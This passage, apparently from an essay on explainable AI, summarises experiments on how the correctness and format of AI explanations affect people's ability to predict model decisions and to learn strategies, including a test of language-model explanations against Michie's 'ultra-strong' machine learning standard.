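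In stricter experiments, people have to use what they have learned. In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart treats one kind of understanding as a skill that people can improve with AI as a tool or collaborator. People show a skill by performing it, so a prediction task tests it better than a questionnaire does.

In one such experiment, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people tried to predict an AI system's decisions and, during training, learned after each attempt whether they were right. The explanations they received were 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent correct, depending on the group. During training, only the 100 percent group did reliably better than guessing, and it did so by the seventh attempt. The 85 percent group did slightly better than the two below it towards the end, so longer practice might have helped. Still, the result suggests that it may be hard to learn a network's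 concepts from labels that are only mostly right.

The form of an explanation matters too. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared people who saw no explanation with three other groups. One group saw scores for how much each factor had counted in the model's decision. Another saw a single change that would have reversed the decision, such as raising an applicant's income to a particular figure. The third saw a range of such values. Only the ranges significantly improved understanding of the model compared with no explanation. Like the experiments with counts in medical testing, this suggests that people sometimes fail to understand something because of how it is presented.

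Language models are not yet reliable at finding the right way to present a concept. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (September 2025) tested them against Donald Michie's "ultra-strong" standard, which requires a machine to teach people what it has learned. The study measured understanding by how well people performed, and concluded that explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach an active learning strategy, a way of choosing what to ask next. Newer models may do better.

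Explanations have worked better when researchers wrote them. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* describes earlier experiments in which researchers turned programs that a computer had learned into pictures and text, which taught people a winning strategy for a simple game. In another experiment, step-by-step explanations helped people rediscover merge sort, an efficient way to put a list in order. The studies also found that an explanation does harm if following it takes more effort than solving the problem without help. That is a reason to keep explanations of easy problems short, but even a very long one might be worth the effort for a concept that people could never have found alone.
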